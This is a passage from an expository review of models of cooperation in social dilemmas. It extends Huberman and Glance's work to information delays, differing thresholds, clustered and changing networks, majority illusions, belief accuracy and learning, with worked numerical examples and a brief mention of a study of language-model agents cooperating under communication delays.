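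Some models delay something other than information. In *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* (2004), the mix of strategies oscillates when players imitate what did well some time ago and the delay is long, but it does not oscillate when the delay is the time between parents playing and their offspring joining the game. Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi (2024), in *Intrinsic noise in structured replicator dynamics modelling time delays*, also study the time offspring take to mature. In their finite, noisy population, cooperation is more common than the noise-free equations predict. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021) lets the delay differ between strategies. When the delay is shorter for cooperators than for defectors, a tipping point appears in the prisoner's dilemma, so the outcome depends on the population's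 initial mix of strategies. Delay has also raised cooperation in a model with agents on a lattice.

Huberman and Glance leave out one way that delay can harm cooperation. Their agents act on old information but don't allow for others being late to learn of their choices. An agent who did would expect the gap between its two imagined futures to stay at 1/n until time τ and only then start to grow. In the group of ten with H = 10, this raises the cooperation threshold from 0.5 to 0.58 when τ = 1 and to 0.99 when τ = 4. At slightly longer delays no agent would cooperate, whether its beliefs were bandwagon or opportunistic, so bandwagon groups are safe from delay only if their members ignore this lag in what others know.

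Game theorists usually study this second effect, in which late news lets defectors benefit for longer. Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, consider two players who each have an agent at each of many locations. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma once at each location, and news of a defection spreads through a network. Suppose there are 20 locations, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. By their condition, full cooperation can survive a temptation payoff (what a defector gets from a cooperator) of up to 22 if news is immediate, but only up to 5 if news can take five rounds to arrive. Doubling the number of locations raises the limit from 5 to about 8.3, because this leaves more time to punish defection.

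Cooperation may not keep falling as delays get longer. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of language-model agents played a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that slow retaliation tempts agents to defect but also interrupts cycles of revenge. There were ten trials at each delay, and a 20-second delay left time for only about three exchanges per trial, so the recovery may be partly due to the short game.

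### Should organisations publish results promptly?

Huberman and Glance advise organisations that want lasting cooperation to give their members timely information about overall results, and warn that delays will lower the average level of cooperation. Their model supports this for opportunistic members, as the fall from 85 to 70 per cent illustrates. It supports the advice much less for bandwagon members, whose cooperation doesn't swing and may even last longer when information is delayed.

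The averaged equation depends on the delay only through ατ, so an organisation might ask its members to reconsider less often instead of publishing sooner. Unlike publishing sooner, though, this would also slow the response that makes contributing worthwhile in the model. Halving α in the group of ten would double the threshold from 0.5 to 1, which E(f) can never exceed.

A well-known theoretical argument favours publishing late. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) showed that when partners see only noisy signs of each other's effort and are patient enough, a shorter reporting lag reduces the possibilities for cooperation. Noisy signals trigger undeserved punishments, but partners who see many signals at once can reserve punishment for cases where nearly all are bad, which rarely happens by accident. The delay is necessary because partners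 who watched the signals arrive would know once they were safe from punishment and could then defect for the rest of the period.

Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, tested this with 248 students, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Players couldn't see each other's choices, but both saw a signal that rose with probability 3/4 in each period if both were cooperating and 1/2 otherwise. One treatment showed the signal live, and another held it back for 15 seconds, or 100 periods. Under the standard theory, a pair could earn at most 20 points per period with live signals and more than 29 with delayed ones.

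The students cooperated about 56 per cent of the time with live signals and no communication, and delay lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, although in theory it can raise it. One reason may be that the original strategy for exploiting a delay is impractical. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that, even with blocks of 20 periods, it would require players patient enough for a match expected to last over 1,000 years. Less lenient strategies need only reasonable patience, but the students do not seem to have found those either.

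The result supports Huberman and Glance's advice but not their reason for it, which was that delay catches people in a cycle of overshooting. Most of the difference was already present in the first choice of each match, before any signal could be late, and delay had no significant further effect once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for those first choices. The students evidently began more warily when reports were late. They may have learned this caution from experience, since delay had made no significant difference in the practice match.

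Evdokimov and Rahman also point to a railway cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, which controlled much of US rail freight in the late nineteenth century. It published statistics every week so that its members could check on one another, but according to the theory of noisy monitoring, it might have done better if it had delayed publication.

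## Letting agents differ and placing them in subgroups and networks

So far, every agent has had the same cooperation threshold and has responded to the whole group's contributions. In most real groups, some people need more persuading to cooperate than others, and people respond mainly to those around them.

### Small differences around a shared belief

Huberman and Glance let agents differ by adding a personal amount to each one's threshold. Suppose these amounts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ′. An agent cooperates if the fraction it perceives, minus its personal amount, exceeds E_crit. Errors already give the perceived fraction a standard deviation of σ. The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add, and √(σ² + σ′²) replaces σ in the formula for ρ(f).

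In the merged group of 12, the uncertainty σ is 0.074. When Huberman and Glance gave the thresholds the same spread, the combined uncertainty rose to 0.104. The average time before cooperation collapsed fell from about 5,000 steps to about 1,300, with times ranging from fewer than 100 to more than 2,000. The collapse was as abrupt as before.

Reluctant members speed up the collapse more than committed members slow it down. When everyone intends to cooperate, a waking member with an average threshold defects with probability 0.004. The probability rises to 0.047 for a member two standard deviations more reluctant and falls to almost zero for a member two standard deviations more committed. Averaged over the whole spread of thresholds, it is about 0.011.

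Lowering p to 0.91 raises the probability almost as much, but cooperation then lasts only hundreds of steps. Huberman and Glance point out that a lower p also shifts the average reading. Another difference is that errors can affect anyone, whereas personal thresholds are permanent. The reluctant members defect first, and the remaining cooperators are harder to turn into defectors. The formula misses this because it treats the group as if its members had new thresholds at every decision.

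Huberman and Glance's formula implies that a spread with a mean of zero lowers the upper limit on group size, although they write that the limit is unchanged. With H = 50, a group of 77 has a threshold of 0.99. If the spread is 0.1, nearly half the members have thresholds above 1 and never cooperate, and the others then see too little cooperation to continue. Solving the averaged equation without errors gives stable cooperation only up to about 61 members. The size at which the long-run state switches, however, stays at 40.

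An even spread of horizons makes the group less cooperative on average, because a shorter horizon raises a member's threshold more than an equally longer one lowers it. In a group of 12 with H = 10, the threshold is 0.63. It rises to 0.79 for a member with a horizon of 8 but falls only to 0.53 for one with a horizon of 12. One can treat these changes in threshold as averaging zero only if the spread of horizons is small.

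### Camps with different beliefs

A group may instead consist of subgroups whose beliefs differ so much that no single average describes them. Huberman and Glance simulated 12 agents in three subgroups, with thresholds of 0.13, 0.47 and 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.98. All the agents started out defecting. The subgroup with the lowest threshold began to cooperate first, then the middle one, and finally the one with the highest, with a pause at each stage.

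If each subgroup has four members and information is up to date, one can calculate how long each stage takes.

| Subgroup | Already cooperating | Contributions it must see | Chance per reading | Average time to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 30 |
| Middling | 4 | 6 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Reluctant | 8 | 10 | 0.2% | 1,100 |

Each subgroup has to see two more contributions than the agents already cooperating intend to make. Later stages take longer because fewer defectors are left to contribute by accident and more cooperators can fail to contribute.

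In a uniform group with the same average threshold, 0.47, the first agent to switch would have to see six accidental contributions at once, which happens in about one reading in 19 million. Diversity helps for the same reason as in Granovetter's crowd, because each subgroup that joins makes it easier for the next to follow. If the middle subgroup were as reluctant as the last one, the four eager agents would be contributing alongside eight free riders. Each of the four would receive 4 × 2.5/12 − 1 = −0.17, which is worse than if nobody cooperated. Huberman and Glance acknowledge that other mixtures can make defection more likely.

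They also merged a cooperating group of six with a defecting group of six, at p = 0.99. The cooperators' threshold was 0.37. The defectors' threshold is 0.67 in the text and 0.63 in the caption, and the caption is probably right. With 0.63, a cooperator switches to defection if it sees four contributions or fewer, and a defector switches to cooperation if it sees eight or more. Because the merged group starts with six cooperators, either switch requires two errors in the same direction. The group stayed half cooperative for a while and then moved to full cooperation or full defection with equal probability.

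Huberman and Glance conclude that diversity improved the chances of cooperation, because a uniform group with the same average threshold would usually have collapsed. They give that average as 0.57, but thresholds of 0.37 and 0.63 average 0.5. A uniform group with a threshold of 0.5 and half its members cooperating would also be equally likely to end in cooperation or defection. In this case diversity does not change the odds of cooperation, but it delays the outcome and lets half the group free ride on the other half in the meantime.

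### Clusters within a larger group

In *Organizational Fluidity and Sustainable Cooperation*, Glance and Huberman arrange agents in a hierarchy, like neighbourhoods within towns within counties. The hierarchy describes how strongly agents affect one another, not their rank. An agent's influence on others falls by a factor a with each level that separates them. Adding up these influences gives the effective size of the group from one agent's point of view.

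Suppose 16 agents form four clusters of four, with a = 4. Each agent counts the four members of its own cluster (including itself) in full and the other 12 at a quarter, so the effective size is 4 + 12/4 = 7. With H = 10, this lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.30.

Structure also lets cooperation start in one place and spread. Glance and Huberman simulated 27 agents in three large clusters, each containing three small clusters of three, with a = 3, H = 10 and p = 0.97. The effective size is 3 + 6/3 + 18/9, again 7. In a flat group of 27 the threshold would be 1.63, so nobody would ever cooperate. In the clustered group it is 0.30, or 2.1 contributions out of 7.

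At the start, only the three agents in one small cluster cooperate.

1. These three see 3 contributions, which is enough for them to continue.
2. Their neighbours in the same large cluster see 3 × 1/3 = 1. They need 1.1 more, which they get if one member of their own small cluster contributes by accident and somebody elsewhere does too. This happens in about 4 per cent of readings.
3. Once all nine agents in the large cluster cooperate, agents in the other large clusters see 9 × 1/9 = 1. They are now where the neighbours were at the start, and cooperation can spread to them in the same way.

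At this rate of error, Glance and Huberman are too optimistic in writing that the original three can sustain cooperation almost indefinitely while everyone else defects. If one of the three's contributions fails, they see only 2, just short of the 2.1 needed, and a member who wakes will defect unless somebody elsewhere contributes by accident. A waking member defects about 4 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a waking neighbour joins, so chance largely determines whether the cluster wins over its neighbours or falls apart.

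This kind of structure suits goods whose effects fade with distance, such as clean air, but not public radio.

### Groups whose members can move or leave

Glance and Huberman then let agents change their position in the hierarchy. When an agent wakes, it reconsiders either whether to cooperate or its position, but not both. To reconsider its position, it compares the long-term payoff it expects there with the payoff it would expect at a randomly chosen position if it kept the same behaviour. It moves if the gain exceeds a "moving barrier", 15 per cent in the main example. If both payoffs are below a "break away threshold", 45 per cent of the highest possible payoff, it forms a new cluster one level away from its old one.

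In that example, 16 agents with H = 4.75 and p = 0.9 started in four clusters of four, all defecting. Most broke away, and once dispersed, all the agents began to cooperate. They then drifted back together, moving towards places where they perceived the most cooperation, until defection broke out in a cluster that had grown too large. Its members left, and the cycle began again. Outdated information caused the cycles in opportunistic groups, but here information was up to date and the agents' movement caused the cycle.

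This follows from the thresholds. If influence falls by a factor of four per level, the four clusters have an effective size of 7 and a threshold of 0.63. With two clusters of eight, the effective size is 10 and the threshold is 1.05, so no bandwagon agent can cooperate. An agent two levels away from everyone else has an effective group size of 1 + 15/16 = 1.94. Its contribution costs 1 and returns 2.5/1.94 = 1.29 to itself, so it no longer faces a dilemma. Breaking away therefore restores cooperation partly by removing the reason to free ride.

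Glance and Huberman found the most cooperation when breaking away was easy and moving between clusters was hard. They call the result "cooperating dis-organizations", because every agent cooperates but works alone. To represent the drawback of dispersal, they made the benefit of a contribution fall as the group's average effective size departed from an ideal of 10. By their formula, 16 fully dispersed agents would lose about 22 per cent of the benefit. Total payoff was then highest at intermediate fluidity. This result is more an illustration of a trade-off than evidence for one, since they chose both the ideal size and the penalty for missing it.

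The model also requires an agent to see the world as the occupant of another position sees it. Glance, Hogg and Huberman require less of agents in *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, where workers compare the production levels of whole firms and move only if a manager invites them and the other firm's production is sufficiently higher. Workers leave the industry when their firm's production falls too low, and a small fraction of those who leave start new firms. Managers face a dilemma too, because a competitor can hire away the workers they pay to train. In the simulations, high productivity went with low turnover, and a small increase in training could set off explosive growth.

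### Networks whose ties form and break

Later models replace the hierarchy with a network, in which each person deals only with particular partners. *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007) simulates populations in which each agent either cooperates with all its partners or defects against all of them. Two cooperators each earn 1 from their tie, and two defectors each earn 0.1. A defector earns between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. Each additional partner costs more to keep than the last. An agent can cut a tie alone, but both sides must agree to a new one. From time to time, an agent copies the behaviour of the highest earner among itself and its partners.

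In some settings, cooperation rose steeply as the population grew from 100 to 1,000 and then levelled off. But across 10,000 random settings with 1,000 agents, an average of 27 per cent of them cooperated, and the most common result was almost no cooperation. The average was 37 per cent when ties had a high cost and 19 per cent when they had a low cost.

Larger payoff deductions for ties help by limiting the number of partners. In one example, having k partners deducts 0.05k² in total from an agent's payoff, so a cooperator gains from adding cooperating partners only up to the tenth. With a smaller deduction of 0.025k^1.75, the limit is 65. When a cooperator with that many partners defects by mistake, it earns a great deal, and many partners copy it before they can all cut their ties. The populations with smaller deductions crashed repeatedly in this way.

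Cooperation spreads when an isolated defector meets a well-connected cooperator. Suppose a defector earns 1.2 from each cooperator, and its only partner is a cooperator who also has three cooperating partners. At the higher tie cost, the cooperator earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and the defector earns 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15, so the defector copies the cooperator. If the defector also had ties to the other three, it would earn 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, and the others would copy it. This helps explain why, at this tie cost, cooperation was about 11 percentage points lower when agents always met new partners through existing ones than when they met them at random.

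Hanaki and colleagues agree with Glance and Huberman that people cooperate more when they interact with few others and can leave. They disagree about tight clusters, which help cooperation in Glance and Huberman's hierarchy but harm it in Hanaki and colleagues' network, because the agents follow different decision rules. Agents in the network imitate success, so they copy a defector who exploits a whole cluster. Agents in the hierarchy never compare earnings, and a tight cluster makes each contribution worth more to the people deciding whether to make it.

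The review *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) reports that changing networks tend to develop a core of cooperators with defectors at the edge, both in simulations and among people. In the laboratory experiment *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours when ties were relatively fixed. When ties changed more freely, selfishness still spread, but participants were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Models in which agents imitate the best earner or have a threshold for cooperation don't predict this switching.

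### When a few people are visible to everyone

Networks also affect what people believe about the rest of the group. In a large group, Huberman and Glance's agents all perceive much the same level of cooperation. People who judge by their neighbours can consistently overestimate or underestimate it, however large the group. In a "majority illusion", most of a person's neighbours do one thing while most of the population does another.

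Schrama, Tilman and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Majority illusion drives the spontaneous emergence of alternative states*, simulated 1,000 users of a shared resource such as a fishery. A few users have far more ties than most. One user at a time looks at what its neighbours last did, forecasts what the population will do next, estimates the state of the resource, and chooses light or heavy use.

With their payoffs, light use pays better when

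0.25z + 0.75r < 0.3,

where z is the share of light users that the agent expects and r is the level of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). Users therefore do best by going against what they think the majority is doing. (The parameter list gives one payoff difference as −0.3, but the other values fit together only if it is +0.3.) The resource level moves towards the actual share of light users, so with full information it settles where z and r are both 0.3.

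In 100 runs on the network, the resource first approached that level, then rose well above it in about 65 runs and fell below it in about 35. Near 0.3 the two choices have almost equal payoffs, so chance determines what the best-connected users do. If they become heavy users, most others see heavy use around them, conclude that it is the norm, and use little themselves, which leaves the resource abundant. If the best-connected users become light users, most others think light use is common and use more, which depletes the resource.

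Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, show that an illusion on this scale arises only under special conditions. If opinions are assigned at random, the probability that more than half the population is under a majority illusion goes to zero as the network grows. If opinions depend on how many ties people have, the probability can go to one, but only in some networks, and it still goes to zero when every pair of people is equally likely to have a tie. In Schrama and colleagues' model, the link between ties and behaviour arises by chance and then sustains itself.

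The illusion does no harm if the most visible users also affect the resource most. When Schrama and colleagues made well-connected users' effect on the resource grow with their number of ties, the two outcomes moved closer together and eventually merged at the full-information level. This removed both the risk of depletion and the chance of abundance. They still recommend better information, partly because the public can lose trust in policymakers who hide the truth. They caution that their network is a rather extreme example and that real users may form communities.

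Whether visible free riders help or harm a group depends on how people respond to what they see. In Schrama and colleagues' work, users forecast what others will do but not how others will respond to them, and they gain by doing the opposite of the majority. Bandwagon agents would instead cooperate only when enough others do. Suppose 10 of 12 bandwagon agents are cooperating, and each needs to see at least two-thirds of its neighbours cooperate to continue. If each cooperator sees only four others, including both defectors, it sees half of its neighbours cooperating and stops contributing, even though five-sixths of the group was cooperating.

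## Checking whether the agents' beliefs are true, and letting agents revise them

An agent in a network can misjudge how many others are cooperating. Even if it counts correctly, it can be wrong about how others will respond to its choice. Bandwagon agents, for instance, cooperate because they expect others to follow them. Because the modeller wrote every agent's decision rule, we can work out whether any others would follow.

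Take the group of 12 with H = 9.5, no errors and up-to-date information, and suppose everyone is cooperating. Each agent thinks that if it defected, nearly four others would have stopped cooperating after five time units, and it values cooperating at +2.1 over its horizon. But if one agent does defect, the others see 11 cooperators. They keep cooperating as long as they see more than eight, so nobody follows. The gap between the two futures stays at 1/12, and cooperating is really worth

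H(b/n − c) = 9.5 × (0.208 − 1) = −7.5.

One can find the true value at other levels by fixing one agent's choice permanently, as that agent assumes in its forecast, and letting the other 11 follow the model's rule. The believed values are for an agent that is currently cooperating.

| Others cooperating, out of 11 | Believed value of cooperating | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +2.1 | −7.5 |
| 9 | +1.1 | −7.5 |
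| 8 | +0.6 | +6.7 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −7.5 |
| 0 | −6.2 | −7.5 |

One agent's choice affects the others only near the threshold. If eight others cooperate, the agent's contribution makes nine, and everyone who wakes from then on cooperates. If it defects, those who wake see eight cooperators and toss a coin, and the group collapses with a probability of about 0.73. The agent greatly underestimates its influence in this case. With seven others, its contribution only brings the group to eight, where agents toss coins, and the likely collapse roughly cancels out the benefit.

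Errors give each agent more influence. At p = 0.93, if one member defects permanently, the other 11 can tolerate fewer misreadings before defecting, and each defects on waking with probability 0.02 instead of 0.004. Cooperation then collapses after about 20 time units on average, compared with about 860 if that member always cooperates. The true value of cooperating rises to about −2, which is still a loss but much closer to what the agent believes.

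### What accurate beliefs would do

Suppose the error-free agents learned the true values in the table, and so cooperated only when exactly eight others did. If everyone cooperated at first, members would defect as they woke until nine cooperators remained. Each of the nine would see eight others cooperating and continue to cooperate, while each of the three free riders would see nine cooperating and continue to defect.

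The new rule changes how everyone responds, so the true values have to be recalculated. A cooperator who left the nine for good would now lose about 2.4, because the others would probably leave too. A free rider who joined them would lose about 9.5, because someone else would soon leave. The rule therefore remains correct when everyone follows it, and three-quarters of the group can cooperate with accurate beliefs.

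This arrangement is fragile. If a single contribution failed, the next cooperator to wake would see only seven others and quit. Universal defection is also compatible with accurate beliefs, because if nobody will respond to a contribution, everyone is right to expect no response. Requiring beliefs to be true therefore leaves more than one possible outcome, as the folk theorem did.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

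A false belief can last if nobody acts in a way that would expose it. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes. A fully cooperating bandwagon group without errors is an example. Its members all think defection would spread, so none of them defects, and they never find out that it wouldn't.

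This defence is weaker when agents make errors. At p = 0.93, each member of the cooperating group switches to defection by mistake about once in 240 time units, and usually switches back about one time unit later. The agent expects nearly one other person to have followed by then. The number of contributions fluctuates by about that much anyway, so the agent would learn little from one such episode. After 20 episodes, an agent that kept records would notice that people weren't following. Huberman and Glance's agents keep no records, so they don't correct their belief.

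### Choices taken as signs of others' choices

The voting study that Huberman and Glance cite is one of two experiments in Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). In the other, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that tolerating it for less time was. The students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, although keeping an arm in cold water does not make the heart healthier.

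In the voting experiment, students imagined an election whose result depended either on how many of their own party's supporters voted or on how unaligned voters behaved. One vote had the same effect in both cases. Students were more willing to vote when the turnout of people like themselves decided the result, as if they could get the others to vote by voting themselves.

Such reasoning can favour cooperation in a social dilemma. Suppose a member thinks that each other person will make the same choice as she does with probability s, and will otherwise choose independently of her. She then expects the fraction cooperating to be higher by (1 + s(n − 1))/n if she cooperates. Multiplying this by b and comparing it with c shows that she will cooperate if

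s > (nc − b)/(b(n − 1)).

With b = 2.5 and c = 1, the required s rises only from about 0.35 in a group of 12 to about 0.40 in a group of 1,000, and the agent doesn't need to look ahead. By contrast, bandwagon agents with a horizon of 9.5 never cooperate in groups of more than 16.

Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theorists consider only what the act causes, so they would tell this member to defect. Evidential decision theorists also consider what the act is evidence for, so they would tell her to cooperate if she still thinks, given everything else she knows, that her choice is evidence about the others' choices.

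Seeing others as similar to oneself can also affect beliefs when one player's choice really does influence another's. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011) studied a two-person dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. People's beliefs about others' responses leaned towards how they would respond themselves, and most people then made the first move that was best given those beliefs. The second player sees the first move before choosing, so the first mover is right to expect some influence and is unsure only about how the second player will react.

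### When influence is real

Imitation would make the agents' belief true. Suppose one member always makes the same choice, and each of the others, on waking, copies someone drawn at random from the whole group. Let g be the difference that the fixed member's choice makes to the chance that another member cooperates. A waking member copies the fixed member with probability 1/n, and otherwise copies someone whose chance of cooperating already differs by g. It follows that g grows at the rate (α/n)(1 − g), and that the gap between the two futures after a time t is

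1 − (1 − 1/n) exp(−αt/n).

This is the forecast that Huberman and Glance's agents make when E(f) = 1. A bandwagon agent in a fully cooperating group of random copiers would therefore be right to value cooperating at +2.1. At lower levels of cooperation, the agent would underestimate its influence, because copying spreads a lone contribution just as fast as a lone defection. But the model contains no copiers, only agents who each expect the others to copy.

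Reputation can also let an agent's choice influence what others do. In 1982 David Kreps and three colleagues showed that a selfish player may cooperate for most of a long repeated dilemma if the other player thinks there is a small chance that he is committed to tit-for-tat. Defecting would reveal that he isn't, and would end the other's cooperation. Reputation can work this way among neighbours who see one another's recycling bins, but not among Huberman and Glance's agents, who observe only the total number of cooperators and so never learn who defected.

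### Must conjectures be consistent?

Economists call a belief about how others will respond to one's own choice a conjectural variation. In 1984 Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler used such beliefs to explain why people might give more to a public good than standard theory predicts, since people who expect others to match their contributions give more. Sugden replied that correct beliefs would make people give less.

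Two neighbours each have 12 hours a week to divide between private work and a shared garden. Each neighbour's payoff is their own private hours multiplied by the total hours both spend on the garden. If each takes the other's contribution as fixed, both give four hours. If each expects the other to match every hour, both give six, which gives them the highest payoff possible with equal contributions.

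But a neighbour who takes the other's hours as fixed actually gives half an hour less for every extra hour the other gives, since the garden now needs less help. If both neighbours learn this and allow for it, each gives only 2.4 hours. Their new beliefs also make them cut back by two-thirds of an hour instead of half. When they allow for that too, each gives about 1.7 hours. As they keep correcting their beliefs, the expected cutback approaches a full hour and their contributions approach zero. Their beliefs match their actual responses only at this limit, where each expects the other to cut back by as much as he or she adds.

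Critics of consistent conjectures, including Thomas Lindh in 1992, objected that people who choose once and simultaneously cannot respond to each other. Each neighbour is then correct to believe that the other's hours are fixed, and both give four hours. If they choose every week, they can respond, but how they respond depends on their plans. If one neighbour plans to match the other's hours from the previous week, the other is correct to expect matching. Sugden's argument allows only one kind of response, the best reply to a contribution that will not change again.

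Accurate beliefs can still benefit the person who holds them. If only one neighbour foresees the half-hour cutback, she gives nothing and the other gives six hours. She gets 72, compared with 64 when both give four hours, and his result falls to 36. This fits McGinty's finding that a player gains individually by not treating others' contributions as fixed. But if both foresee the cutback, each gets only 46, so the neighbours face a second dilemma over what to believe.

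The cutback does not arise in Huberman and Glance's dilemma, because each contribution is worth the same no matter how many others are made. Sugden's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a negative response in this dilemma, but it raises the question of why agents should keep expecting a positive one.

### Norms and expectations that change

Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, lets people revise what they believe after every round. A person chooses an effort x to maximise

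π(x, x̃) − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − ỹ)² − ½A₃(x − x̃)² − ½A₄(x − G)².

The first term, π, is the person's material payoff if the others contribute x̃ on average, as the person expects. The remaining terms are psychological or social costs, each growing with the square of a difference. The A₁ term is the discomfort of departing from one's personal norm y, the effort one thinks is right. The A₂ term is the disapproval one expects from others, who one believes consider ỹ right. The A₃ term is the discomfort of acting differently from how one expects others to act. The last term is the cost of departing from a standard G that an outside authority promotes, such as a government or a church.

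After everyone has acted, each person sees the others' average effort and adjusts all three attitudes. Each attitude moves part of the way towards three things.

| Attitude | Moves towards |
|---|---|
| Personal norm y | The person's own last effort, others' average effort, the authority's standard |
| Belief about others' norms ỹ | The person's own norm, others' average effort, the authority's standard |
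| Expected effort of others x̃ | The person's belief about others' norms, others' average effort, the authority's standard |

People thus come to approve of what they have been doing, assume that others think as they do, and expect others to act on what they think is right. Observing others corrects these beliefs, and the authority's influence moves them closer to its standard.

For example, suppose ten people face the earlier payoffs, with b = 2.5 and c = 1, and can contribute any effort between 0 and 1. A full contribution costs each of them 0.75 more than it returns to them. Suppose also that A₁, A₂ and A₃ equal 1, there is no authority, and each influence closes a quarter of the difference per round. The best effort is then the average of the three attitudes minus 0.25. If everyone starts with all three attitudes at 0.8, they contribute 0.55 in the first round. They see that the others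 gave less than they expected, so they lower their norms and expectations and contribute 0.47 in the second round and 0.38 in the third. By the eighth round they contribute nothing.

When an authority asks for full contributions and the weights stay the same, effort settles at about 0.67, while everyone expects the others to average about 0.83. People observe the true average in every round, but their expectations stay too high because the authority keeps pulling them up. Learning from experience therefore doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs in this model.

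An authority's request can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a simulation by Gavrilets, an authority asked people who shared a resource to harvest less. They came to expect smaller harvests from others, which made it more profitable to harvest more themselves, and total harvesting rose.

The people in Gavrilets's model resemble conditional cooperators because they dislike disapproval and standing out, which makes them willing to contribute when others do. They choose what is best for the current round and take the others' efforts as given, so they don't contribute in the belief that they will influence others. Replacing Huberman and Glance's expectation function with this model would therefore let beliefs change, but it would also change why people cooperate.

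Agents can also forecast others' behaviour from a trend. In *Individual Decision-Making in Coupled Agent-Environment Systems*, by Peterson, Sinha and colleagues (2026), 900 agents on a grid chose between protecting and degrading their environment. In some versions, the agents predicted their neighbours' behaviour by fitting a straight line to the last ten steps. Prediction gave behaviour a kind of momentum and made the environment swing more strongly between good and bad condition. At one slow rate of adaptation, the environment collapsed when fairly consistent decision-makers had short memories and recovered when they had longer ones.

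### False beliefs that become true

*False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms* (Morsky and Akçay, 2021) shows that people who overestimate how much others cooperate can create the cooperation they expected. One of its examples is Morpheus, a file-sharing program that displayed its total numbers of users and shared files. These totals suggested that people shared generously, although most shared relatively little.

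When others cooperate, members of the model community feel good about cooperating and guilty about defecting. Each person cooperates if the fraction they believe is cooperating reaches their threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd. If everyone knows the true fraction cooperating, p, it changes at the rate F(p) − p, where F(p) is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below p. This has the same form as Huberman and Glance's equation for the average fraction cooperating. When thresholds average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a community can settle near either full cooperation or none.

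Newcomers are naive. They believe that 99.3 per cent of members cooperate, and nearly all newcomers contribute. Naive members learn the true level of cooperation at a rate proportional to how far it falls short of that belief. They then become "savvy" and use the true level to decide whether to contribute. Savvy members may become disappointed and leave, also at a rate proportional to the shortfall. People who have left eventually forget their disappointment and can be recruited again.

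The parameter ℓ sets the speed of learning, and ω sets the speed of leaving. If the community reaches a steady state with some people inside and some outside, the savvy share of its members is 1/(1 + ω/ℓ). Faster leaving raises the share of naive members, whose contributions persuade some of the savvy to contribute as well. With the thresholds above, the community can no longer settle at a low level of cooperation once ω/ℓ exceeds about 0.2, when about one member in six is naive. Only about 16 per cent of savvy members cooperate just below this point, but just above it cooperation rises until almost everyone contributes.

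By then the naive belief is true. Members who learn the real level see that it matches what they expected, so they have no reason to leave or stop contributing, and cooperation no longer depends on anyone being wrong. In the error-free group of 12, however, the agents' belief stays false no matter how long they cooperate, because a single defection will still not spread in the way they expect.

Exaggeration works less well if people are harder to persuade. When thresholds average 0.7, a community whose members all know the true level has almost no cooperation. A steady flow of naive newcomers can still sustain cooperation, but below the level the newcomers expect. In some runs, the community grew, members learned the truth and left, and a small group of mostly naive members started the cycle again. In others, the community died out.

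*What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) also lets people's willingness to contribute depend on what they expect others to do and what they think others expect of them. In that framework, accurate beliefs can sustain collective action, which in turn fulfils the expectations behind it. The two accounts are compatible because Morsky and Akçay's lower-threshold community needs the exaggeration only to reach a level of cooperation that accurate beliefs can then sustain.

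### Learning from payoffs alone

In some other models, agents cooperate without any beliefs about other people. In the learning model of the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, each agent has an aspiration, a payoff it considers satisfactory. It becomes more likely to repeat a choice that gave it a higher payoff than this, and less likely to repeat one that gave it a lower payoff. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, which builds on their work, reports that pairs of such agents tend to cooperate if some possible payoffs are above their aspirations and others are below.

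Suppose everyone in the group of ten aspires to a payoff of 0.5. If they all defect, they each get 0, so they are dissatisfied and try something else, whereas if they all cooperate, they each get 1.5 and continue. Cooperators are satisfied whenever at least seven people contribute, so a group with up to three free riders can also persist, because nobody in it has a reason to change.

To move from universal defection to cooperation, enough people have to try cooperating at the same time. If all ten chose by tossing a coin, the required seven or more would cooperate about 17 per cent of the time. With the same b and c, a group of 100 would need at least 61 cooperators, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,000 would need at least 601, which would happen about once in ten billion tries. Large groups of these learners, like Huberman and Glance's agents, therefore have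 trouble escaping defection because many people have to deviate together.

Learning from payoffs can also look like a response to others' cooperation. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) uses such learning to explain two patterns seen in experiments. People often cooperate more after others have cooperated, but in the "moody" version they do so mainly if they themselves cooperated in the previous round. In the paper's model, players repeat choices whose payoffs satisfy them. A cooperator among many cooperators earns a good payoff and keeps cooperating, while a defector among them earns even more and keeps defecting. Evidence that cooperation follows cooperation is therefore not enough to show that anyone holds a bandwagon belief.

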